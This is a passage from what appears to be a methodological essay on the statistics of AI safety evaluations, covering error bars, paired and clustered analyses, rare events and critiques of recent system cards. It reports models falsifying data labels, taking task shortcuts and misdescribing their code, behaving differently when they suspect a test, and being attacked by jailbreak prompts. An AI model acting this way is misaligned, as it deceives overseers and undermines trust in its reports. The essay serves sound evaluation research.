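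In the earlier invented example, refusals fell from 20% to 12% and sycophancy rose from 10% to 18%. Suppose a control fine-tune on neutral data ends at 13% refusals and 11% sycophancy. Further training alone would then explain 7 of the 8 points by which refusals fell, but only 1 of the 8 by which sycophancy rose. The evaluator could reasonably attribute most of the rise in sycophancy to the new data, but not most of the fall in refusals.

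## Uncertainty: rare events, zeros, training runs and many tests

The control fine-tune in that example ended at 11% sycophancy, but a second control trained on the same data might have ended at 9% or 14%. Other prompts, or fresh answers to the same prompts, would also have given somewhat different rates. If an evaluator tests many behaviours, a few will seem to change by chance alone. Most published error bars cover only some of these sources of uncertainty.

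### What common error bars cover

A *standard error* estimates how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the procedure. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. Its width depends on which parts of the procedure the evaluator imagines repeating. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

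total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

A model's score can vary because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time (prediction variance) and because another, equally good set of prompts would give a different score (data variance). Fine-tuning adds a third source of variance, the *seed*, which is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples.

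| Error bar | Choice of prompts | Sampling of answers | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated tests of one model on the same prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Standard error across independent prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread across training seeds, all tested on the same prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interval from resampling both prompts and training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wang gives an example of how the error bar in the top row can mislead. Of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model repeats its answers on every run, B scores higher every time and the spread across runs is zero. But a score near 50 on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5, so a different set of 100 questions could easily put A ahead.

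Whether to count the choice of prompts as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Most safety claims are about the wider population. Variation between training runs also matters only for some claims. A company deciding whether to release one model needs to know how that model behaves, whereas a researcher who says that a dataset causes sycophancy is making a claim about other training runs too.

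None of these error bars covers a judge's systematic mistakes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring variation in the judge model and its instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

Sampling several answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (its randomness setting) to get steadier scores. A model that says "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time will always say "yes" at temperature zero, so the score then measures different behaviour.

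### Pairing the answers

Suppose the fall in refusals from 20% to 12% came from 400 prompts, so the baseline model refused 80 and the fine-tuned model 48. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a change of −8 points with a margin of 5.1. Both models answered the same prompts, though, and a *paired* analysis uses the individual switches. If *a* prompts switched towards refusal and *b* switched away from it, out of *n*, then

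standard error of the change = √[(a + b) − (a − b)²/n] / n.

If 8 prompts switched to a refusal and 40 switched away from one, the change is −8 points and the margin is only 3.3 points. If 24 switched to a refusal and 56 switched away, the change is the same but the margin is 4.3 points. Pairing narrows the margin more when the two models respond the same way to more of the prompts.

Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance, and by about 8 for a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing only requires keeping the label of every answer, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation.

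### Related prompts

These formulas assume that each prompt supplies separate information. Evaluators often write several versions of one scenario, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ* within a group,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the standard error grows by the square root of that number. If the 400 prompts were really 40 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the changes had a correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, the design effect would be 3.7. The margin of 3.3 points would become 6.4, and the 8-point fall in refusals would only just be distinguishable from zero.

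*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how grouping affects uncertainty, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker in programming tasks, where 40 tasks, 20 from each of two code repositories, gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

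The usual remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which treats each group as the unit. Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large for one reading test, 1.10 times for another, and 1.88 times for a mathematics test that puts the same 250 questions in ten languages. Clustering is unreliable with few groups. On Qiu's ten templates, resampling whole templates raised the coverage only to 85%. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from other questions brought it close to 95%.

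This could matter for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic tested in seven languages. Its increase of 0.19 points in over-refusals without a system prompt is the difference between two rates, each with a margin of 0.05 points. Treating the samples as unrelated gives the increase a margin of 0.07. If the prompts are translations of one another and Miller's factor of 1.88 applies, the margin becomes 0.13, which is still smaller than the increase. A factor of 3 would make the margin 0.21, which is larger than the increase.

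### How small a change can the test detect?

Kaplan (2026) combines several of these ideas in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with controls trained only on correct advice. For two of his three behaviours, he wrote 30 questions in six wordings each and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions.

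He also ran a *null test*, comparing two independent sets of answers from the same model, so any difference had to be noise. Across 40 model configurations and three behaviours, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 3 of 120 comparisons, no more than chance would produce.

The smallest change that such a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). For self-interested behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched on, that smallest change was about 3 points. For harmful requests, where Kaplan had only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points. After training on correct advice, refusals of those requests fell from 87% to 79%, a drop the test couldn't distinguish from no change. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

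An evaluator who finds no significant change should therefore say how large a change remains possible. Kaplan uses the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If that interval runs from −3 to +1 points, a change of up to 3 points in either direction is still plausible.

Even a tight bound applies only to the setting tested. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the self-interested answer about as often as its control. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than its control, a gap that asking more questions with reasoning on would not have revealed.

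### Thirty-four flags against seventy-three

Rare behaviours need far more tests. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn in a simulated workspace. A monitor then graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

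Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at severity 4. The ratio is 34/73 = 0.47. Because ratios are skewed, statisticians calculate the interval on the log scale and convert it back. With equal numbers of tasks and rare events, the standard error of the log-ratio is

√(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.208.

The log-ratio is −0.764, with a 95% interval from −1.171 to −0.357, which gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.70 for the ratio. OpenAI describes the change as 53% fewer flags, and the data are consistent with a reduction of about 30% to 69%. The difference in rates is 0.07 percentage points, or about 7 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks, with an interval from 3.5 to 11. The ratio's precision depends on the number of flags, 107, so its interval would be just as wide if the same flags had come from five million tasks.

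This calculation treats the flags as independent. They probably aren't, for two reasons that would change the interval in opposite directions. First, both models were given the same tasks, and some tasks may have been likely to produce flags for both. If 20 tasks drew a flag for each model, a paired analysis would narrow the interval to between 0.34 and 0.64. Second, some tasks may come from the same project or employee. If the flags came in groups of four related tasks, the standard error would double and the interval would run from 0.21 to 1.05, which would be consistent with no improvement. OpenAI's text doesn't include the overlap or the grouping.

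The interval also doesn't account for differences between the simulation and real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so *stated* awareness doesn't seem to explain the result.

### An observed zero

If a behaviour has a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives p ≈ 3/n, an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

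When Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do. The upper limit on the falsification rate with the explanation is 0.015%, about a tenth of the ordinary rate, so the explanation very likely made a difference. But all 20,000 runs used the same research task, so this limit doesn't apply to other tasks. Similarly, 300 harmless answers to 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways, may support an upper limit closer to 10% than 1% if the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario.

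The usual formula for a standard error gives exactly zero when a behaviour never occurs. In the child-safety table of the Sonnet 5 system card, several entries for other models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are listed as 0.00% or 100% with no interval. Entries just above zero have a related problem. Fable 5's refusal rate on claude.ai is 0.12% with a margin of 0.15 points, so its interval includes negative rates. If that is an ordinary 95% margin, the test had about 2,000 answers, and a result of zero on a set of that size would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15%.

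Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that symmetric intervals are usually much too narrow for small tests, and recommend alternatives, including Bayesian ones. A test with thousands of answers can have the same problem if the behaviour is rare enough, as the child-safety table illustrates. For 2 events in 2,000 answers, the symmetric interval runs from −0.04% to 0.24%, whereas an exact one runs from 0.01% to 0.36%.

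### Ratios with a zero in them

Suppose a behaviour never appears before fine-tuning and appears five times afterwards, in equal samples. The ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add a small number to both counts, but the result depends on the number:

| Added to each count | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.8 |

These ratios all make the evidence look stronger than it is. If fine-tuning had no effect, each of the five events would be equally likely to fall in either sample, and all five would fall in the same sample 1 time in 16. An exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to infinity.

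In genomics, Quinn and colleagues advise analysts to show that their treatment of zeros doesn't change the interpretation. They also distinguish something that is absent from something that is present but wasn't counted. An outcome table can contain both kinds of zero. If no other model was available to take over an answer, the zero in that category is real and the evaluator can drop the category. A zero for harmful compliance usually means only that none was observed in the test.

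ALDEx2 deals with missed counts by drawing many plausible sets of shares from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over shares that add up to one. For the zero against five, with half a count added before drawing, the middle 95% of the log-ratios run from 0.5 to 9.3, and the median is 3.1. With a whole count added they run from 0.2 to 5.5, with a median of 2.1. The draws give a much more honest picture than a single number, although the upper end still comes mostly from the added count. (In sequencing, the unknown total adds further uncertainty.)

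Newer ratio methods handle zeros without adding anything to the counts. Faugeras (2026), in *Coherent Ratios for Compositional Data Analysis with Zeros*, replaces the ratio x<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>0</sub> with x<sub>i</sub>/(x<sub>0</sub> + x<sub>i</sub>), which always lies between 0 and 1. With 5 compliant answers and 270 refusals, the new ratio is 1.8%, and with no compliant answers it is 0. The reference category, here refusals, must not be empty. Faugeras also offers versions that allow zeros in any category, but their results can change when an analyst leaves out an unrelated category.

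This method solves the arithmetic problem but adds no information. It gives 0 for no events in 10 tests and also for no events in 10,000. When it is applied to counts before and after fine-tuning, a rise from zero events to one and a rise from zero to five both give 1. An evaluator would still need an interval to show how uncertain each result is.

If a model answers a question with a single word and no prior reasoning, Miller recommends using the model's probability for that word instead of sampling an answer. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of giving the harmful answer to each of 300 yes-or-no questions. Sampling once per question will produce no harmful answers 55% of the time, while the probabilities show the 0.2% rate directly and would also show a rise to 0.6%. But this method requires access to the probabilities, and it is hard to apply to a page of instructions whose harm depends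 on hundreds of words.

If a behaviour appears in none of one model's answers and in five of the other's, it is probably most useful to report both counts, the upper limit on the first model's rate and the text of the five answers.

### One training run or several?

In a study of 138 harmless fine-tunes, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance differed between the three seeds of the same model and dataset by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. In 4 of the 40 LoRA combinations, the seeds fell on both sides of the 10-point threshold, so whether the fine-tune was classed as weakening refusal depended on the seed.

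The models always gave their most likely answer to the same 288 requests, so randomness in sampling answers can't account for these differences. The choice of requests may account for some of the typical spread. If three models each complied with a random fifth of 288 requests, their highest and lowest rates would differ by about 4 points on average, which is far too little to explain a spread of 26 points.

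Kaplan found closer agreement between repeated runs. Two runs on entirely harmful advice lowered aligned answers by 12.1 and 12.4 points, and a repeat at 75% harmful advice also matched the original within the margin of error. But he repeated only three of his fine-tunes, once each, so the larger study better shows how misleading a single run can be.

Suppose three runs on flattering data raise sycophancy by 12, 15 and 24 points. The average is 17 points and the standard deviation is 6.2. With only three runs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 1.5 to 32.5 points. Five runs with the same spread would halve the margin, to about 8 points. Testing one of the models on thousands more prompts would not narrow this interval. The control fine-tune needs several seeds too, since an unusual control distorts the comparison just as much.

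Training runs that use the same recipe with different seeds are also related, as are different wordings of one scenario. Cao and colleagues treat each run as a separate case and list this among their limitations. Their 138 models come from 46 combinations of model, dataset and training method, and from only eight original models, so a correlation across all 138 provides less evidence than one across 138 independent models would.

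### Dozens of behaviours

An audit like Anthropic's scores several dozen traits. If an evaluator tested 40 behaviours at the 5% level and fine-tuning had changed none of them, two would still appear to change on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which is standard in genomics, is less strict. It aims to keep the false discovery rate below 5% on average. The evaluator ranks the *p-values* (the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest, and compares the value at rank *k* with 5% × k/40. Every behaviour down to the last one that passes counts as a finding. In an invented example, seven of the 40 behaviours have p-values below 0.05:

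| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.00125 | 0.00750 |
| 7 | 0.0400 | 0.00125 | 0.00875 |

Bonferroni keeps two of the seven and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. Neither method corrects for variation between training runs if the error bars omit it. If one seed happened to make the model more compliant in general, dozens of behaviours could pass the corrected tests together, and all of them might disappear in the next training run.

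Correction also makes real harm easier to miss. Under the Bonferroni limit, a behaviour that never appeared before fine-tuning would have to appear 11 times in an equally large sample afterwards to count as a finding. For severe harms, such as working weapon instructions, it makes more sense to investigate every uncorrected signal and keep the correction for claims about which behaviours changed.

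When several behaviours are measured, the one with the largest change may have come top partly by luck. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven behaviours, and aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for that behaviour and found a fall of 12 points. The two results don't conflict, because the early estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 7 to 30 points. Some shrinkage is normal after this kind of selection, and retesting with new prompts is the simplest protection against overestimating the change.

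A joint model can correct for some of this luck without new data. It estimates all the changes together and pulls each one towards the average, more strongly where the measurement is noisy:

estimate = average + w × (observed change − average), where w = V / (V + SE²).

Here *V* is the variance of the true changes across behaviours and *SE* is the standard error of the behaviour's measured change. Suppose the average change is +2 points, the true changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, and one behaviour rose by 14 points with a standard error of 4. Then w = 9/25 = 0.36, and the estimate is 6.3 points. If the standard error were 1, the estimate would be 12.8 points.

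The same kind of statistical model can include separate terms for prompts, groups of prompts and training runs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses this approach to compare six language models on 1,497 shared questions. It reports that claims about which model ranked higher were supported only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons. NIST tested a related approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. That approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it required more assumptions.

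Joint models are most useful when an evaluator has many behaviours, few prompts for each and several training runs. Eight behaviours provide little information about how much the true changes vary, so how far the model pulls the estimates toward one another is partly guesswork. The method also assumes that fine-tuning affects the behaviours in similar ways. If it affected only hacking requests, a joint model would shrink the estimate of the only real change, so the evaluator should publish the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates.

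## What a report should contain, and how published safety reports compare

Raw counts are the most useful numbers an evaluator can publish, because readers can calculate every rate and ratio from them. But they don't show how the evaluator chose the prompts, whether the judge changed, or what other training would have done to the model. The table below lists what a report on one behaviour should include, with an invented entry.

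In the invented case, a company fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service conversations in which the agent agrees to everything the customer asks. The company wants to know whether the model now complies with more harmful requests. The counts come from the earlier example with 400 requests.

| Item | What to report | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome counts | Every category before and after, plus a matching benign set | Refusal 340 → 272, deflection 40 → 48, compliance 16 → 60, incoherence 4 → 20. Benign requests refused: 32 → 12 of 400 |
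| Denominator rule | Which answers count, and when the evaluator decided this | All 400 requests, including incoherent answers; decided before training |
| Size of the change | Percentage points and log-odds | Compliance 4% → 15%: +11 points, +1.44 in log-odds |
| Reference | What the change is relative to | The baseline model. Log-ratio of compliance to refusal: +1.54 |
| Anchors | Results on known cases, now and last time | Judge flagged 2 of 1,000 stored harmless answers in both runs; baseline retested on the same day |
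| Control fine-tune | Same training without the ingredient in question | Same conversations with neutral replies: 7% compliance on average |
| Training seeds | The result of every run | Agreeable replies: 13%, 15%, 18.5%. Neutral replies: 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Intervals | 95% intervals, and what they cover | This model, across prompts: +7.5 to +14.5 points. Agreeable against neutral replies, across training runs: +2 to +15 points |
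| Permitted claim | The broadest statement that the data support | Agreeable replies probably made this model comply with more requests of this kind |

The interval for this model is paired, based on 50 requests that switched to compliance and 6 that switched away from it. The interval for the agreeable replies is wider because it is based on only six training runs, and it applies only to these 400 requests.

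A press release would be misleading if it summarised this entry as "Agreeable training data makes AI models almost four times as willing to help criminals." The ratio is right, since 15% is 3.75 times 4%, but the summary leaves out the low starting rate. It also attributes the whole increase to the agreeable replies, although the control models' rate rose by 3 points without them. Results from one base model can't support a claim about "AI models" in general. The fine-tuned model also refuses fewer benign requests, so it may be refusing less of everything.

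The data would support this wording: "After training on agreeable conversations, the model complied with 60 of 400 harmful requests, up from 16. Models trained on neutral versions of the same conversations complied with 28 on average, so the agreeable replies probably account for most of the rise."

Medicine has had such checklists for decades, and the CONSORT rule of reporting both absolute and relative effects applies directly here. NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and all similar questions also applies, and a report should include it with the permitted claim. Outside institutes have also begun to review how AI companies report their tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a review of transparency, verifiability and reporting practice that covers five Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google.

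A system card usually compares a finished model with its predecessor and makes no claim about the effect of a particular dataset, so it would be unfair to criticise it for lacking control fine-tunes or repeated training runs. The other items in the table still apply.

### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic does several of these things well in its card for Claude Sonnet 5. It reports results for harmful and benign prompts over the same policy areas and languages, with margins of error, which made it possible to separate sensitivity from criterion earlier. Where the tests have changed, it also gives new figures for older models and warns that these may differ from the figures in earlier cards. Readers should therefore compare Sonnet 5 with the Sonnet 4.6 figures in the new card, rather than those in Sonnet 4.6's own card, to get the same protection as rerunning the baseline.

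The tables for single prompts omit the number of answers, but a reader can estimate it from the margins of error. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent answers, Sonnet 5's harmless response rate of 96.65% ± 0.15 implies about 55,000 answers, and Claude Fable 5's rate of 96.94% ± 0.21 implies about 26,000.

The reason is probably a difference in settings. Anthropic pools answers given with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) for its Sonnet and Opus models, but reports Fable and Mythos models with thinking only. The two Sonnet models are therefore compared under the same settings, while a comparison between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 reflects differences in both model and settings. Separate rates with and without thinking would let readers compare the models under the same setting.

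If each prompt appears in seven languages and under both settings, the 55,000 answers come from only about 4,000 distinct prompts, so the earlier caution about related prompts applies to these margins.

Another weakness is that the card describes some results as unchanged when they are also consistent with a fall. In simulated conversations about child safety, without a system prompt, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 92% (± 3) and Sonnet 5 in 88% (± 3). Anthropic describes the two as within the margin of error. The change is −4 points, with an interval of about −8 to 0 if the samples are treated as independent. A fall of 8 points fits these data as well as no change does, but readers would not learn this from the phrase "within the margin of error" alone. On claude.ai, the rate rose from 85% to 96%, which is well outside the margins.

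The automated audit raises a different problem. A judge model scores every simulated session on nearly every trait, so even a conversation about personal finance receives a score for political propaganda. This is a sensible way to keep the denominator the same for every model, but it dilutes the averages. Suppose a trait comes up in 100 of 2,900 sessions, with an average score of 6 in those and 1 in the others. The overall average is 1.17. If the next model averages 3 where the trait comes up, the overall average falls only to 1.07, so a chart of these averages would hardly show that a severe problem had halved.

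Anthropic recommends the scores mainly for comparing models. Reporting the number of sessions at or above a stated score would help readers more, because they can understand "40 sessions scored 6 or higher" without comparing it to another model's result.

The audit results also depend on the investigator, the model used to create situations and elicit bad behaviour. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic switched to a more capable investigator, which it believes made the sessions deeper and more realistic. A better investigator may elicit more misbehaviour from any model, so a new model tested with it could look worse than an old one tested without it. Anthropic therefore says the results can't be compared with its earlier ones for Mythos 5. It could not retest Mythos 5 before the launch, so it left the comparison out. This was the right decision because readers would probably have misused the number, and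 other developers should do the same.

Anthropic also gave an instance of Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions, asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment chapter was fair, and published the reply. According to the reply, the chapter was fair overall, but staff had listed more regressions in narrow categories of harm than the prose conveyed, though the chart showed them all. The reply also said the draft omitted that most of the behaviours flagged in the audit appeared only under adversarial prompting, a caveat that affects how to read every score in the audit. Publishing these objections is better than publishing none, although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

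### GPT-6 Astra and prompts chosen from earlier failures

OpenAI includes similar warnings in its card for GPT-6 Astra. Scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The figures for earlier models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released.

One of the main tests, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and says the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI says it used hard cases because recent models had scored close to full marks on the older tests, which is a good reason.

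Choosing prompts this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose there are 10,000 requests, and an old and a new model each fail on 500 of them. They have different weak spots and share only 200 failures:

| Prompts tested | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 requests | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| The 500 on which the old model failed | 500 (100%) | 200 (40%) |
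| The 500 on which the new model failed | 200 (40%) | 500 (100%) |

Although the models are equally safe, the new one seems to fail 60% less often on a test built from the old model's failures. A test built from the new model's failures would show the reverse.

For the same reason, a real improvement looks larger than it is. If the new model failed on 250 of the 10,000 requests, including 150 that the old model also failed on, the true failure rate would have halved. Measured only on the old model's 500 failures, the reduction would be 70%.

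Chance adds to the distortion if the evaluator scores the old model on the same answers used to select the prompts. Some of those failures were due to chance, and the same model would do better on a second attempt. The evaluator should have both models answer every prompt again. This removes the distortion due to chance, but not the distortion due to the models' different weaknesses.

How much this affects the comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on which models' failures were used to build the test. Sol was at a special disadvantage if many of the prompts came from its own failures, but neither model was if they came mainly from models older than Sol. The phrase "existing models" could mean either. OpenAI's statement that Astra performed on par with or better than Sol across all its safety evaluations would be easier to interpret if the card named the models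 that supplied the failures.

A fresh prompt set would resolve the question. The evaluator would draw new requests from the same kind of traffic, without looking at any model's answers, and test both models on them. In the invented case, both would fail on about 5%. The drawback is that the set must be large, especially when failures are rare. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% four times out of five takes about 900 prompts per model, while detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% equally reliably takes about 9,400.

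Selecting prompts symmetrically takes less work. The evaluator runs both models on a large pool of prompts and keeps every prompt on which either model fails. In the example, that gives 800 prompts, and each model fails on 500 of them, so the comparison is fair, but only between those two models. A person or an automated grader still has to judge both models' answers to the whole pool.

### Jailbreak tests

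The same distinction matters for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. In jailbreak tests on cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models, so it says the lower refusal rates of Sol and GPT-5.5 are expected. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much harder Astra is to attack in general, since attackers will design new prompts for Astra, as they did for its predecessors.

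Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is a good control for the possibility that Astra had only learned to recognise the style of the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't remove the selection effect if that attacker was also aimed at older models.

The multi-turn tests come closer to doing so. The attacker can read the model's answers and change its approach, so each model faces attacks shaped to its own weaknesses. The attackers were also quite different from those used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the fixed prompts provide.

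In those tests, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model withstands a single attempt 99% of the time but a hundred attempts only 37% of the time. Halving the chance to 0.5% raises these figures to 99.5% and 61%. The same improvement can look small or large depending on the budget, so a report should give the whole curve of scores against budgets, as OpenAI does, or at least state the budget beside the score.

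### Corrections and changed tests

OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of the Astra card. In September, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, three weeks after publication, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test that it had run with the wrong configuration. The log lets a reader who quoted the original card see what has changed, which would be hard to tell if the company had replaced the document without notice.

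The log also describes an update to some of the alignment tests. OpenAI ran Astra on the new versions and put the results in an appendix. Astra now has scores on both versions, which can help readers compare old results with new ones. If a model scored 90% on the old version and 84% on the new one, the change in the test would account for a drop of about 6 points for that model. Another model might lose 2 points or 12, so one model's scores are only a rough guide. Running two or three older models on both versions would show how much the difference varies.

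### Reductions without a starting rate

In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included a much-quoted result on sycophancy. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the rate had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had measured this on a random sample of answers from live traffic and labelled the result preliminary. Using real traffic was a strength, because nobody had picked the conversations for being difficult. But the card gave no starting rate for these measurements, and the practical effect depends on it:

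| Starting rate | After a 69% reduction | Sycophantic answers avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31% | 7 |
| 5% | 1.55% | 35 |
| 20% | 6.2% | 138 |

Readers also can't compare the two percentages, since free and paying users may have started at different rates. The same card does report both models' scores on a separate test that used a fixed set of messages: 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. These scores confirm that sycophancy fell, but readers can't use GPT-4o's score as the missing starting rate, because OpenAI chose the messages partly for how likely they were to draw out bad answers.

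More recent practice is mixed. In its short safety overview for Astra, OpenAI (2026) writes that the model received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol over more than 54,000 tasks, but gives no counts. The full card reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which shows how rare the flags were. Most people will read only the overview, which could have given these counts in the same space.

For attacks hidden in web pages and other outside material, OpenAI reports that the share Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Because OpenAI gives both rates, readers can calculate that successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and can decide whether the drop of 3.56 percentage points or the eighteenfold reduction matters more to them.

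### The Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic's November 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card gives plain counts for some results. In one exercise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria and 14 of 16 working on rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

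Anthropic published the counts, so readers can calculate the uncertainty, which is large. The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%. The participants were also guessing how they would have done without help. Comparing them with a second group that worked without the model would give much better evidence.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint about the biology results: Anthropic doesn't make clear how high a score would have triggered its next risk threshold. He agrees that the model had not reached that threshold, but the complaint is still a good one, because if nobody knows the threshold in advance, a company can always describe its latest result as falling short. An evaluator should fix the denominator before training for the same reason.

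The card also contains a summary by an outside evaluator, METR (2026), which states the conditions of its work unusually clearly. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and received no payment. It drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Readers can therefore tell that the summary may not describe the released model exactly. Every result in a system card should likewise state which snapshot was tested and when.

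The most serious gap concerns tests that the model recognises as tests. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal activity, and reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) welcomes the effort but finds the wording confusing, and objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

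The direction matters because the error could go either way. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats an implausible scenario as a game, and plays the villain because nothing seems to be at stake, will look more dangerous.

A small experiment shows how much the effect could distort a comparison between models. In work that peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes as very tentative, two Claude models received a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

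| Share of attempts that took the shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

The newer model's advantage is 46 points when the prompt announces a test and 23 when it doesn't. An evaluator whose prompts look artificial might therefore report 46, while users would get something closer to 23. These results come from a single task and a few days' work, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But neither stored answers nor a repeated baseline would have revealed the problem, because the older model hardly reacts to the extra line. Detecting it requires running the new model on matched prompts with and without signs of a test.

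The same investigation shows why it is useful to read the answers behind a count. Some attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked innocent at first, so peralice suspected faults in the grader. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using numbers that differed slightly but importantly from those in its code.

The 2026 cards give readers more information than the GPT-5 card, including intervals, retested predecessors, stated thresholds and warnings about comparability. They are weakest on how the developer selected the prompts, how large a change an "unchanged" result could have missed, and how recognising a test affects the model's answers.

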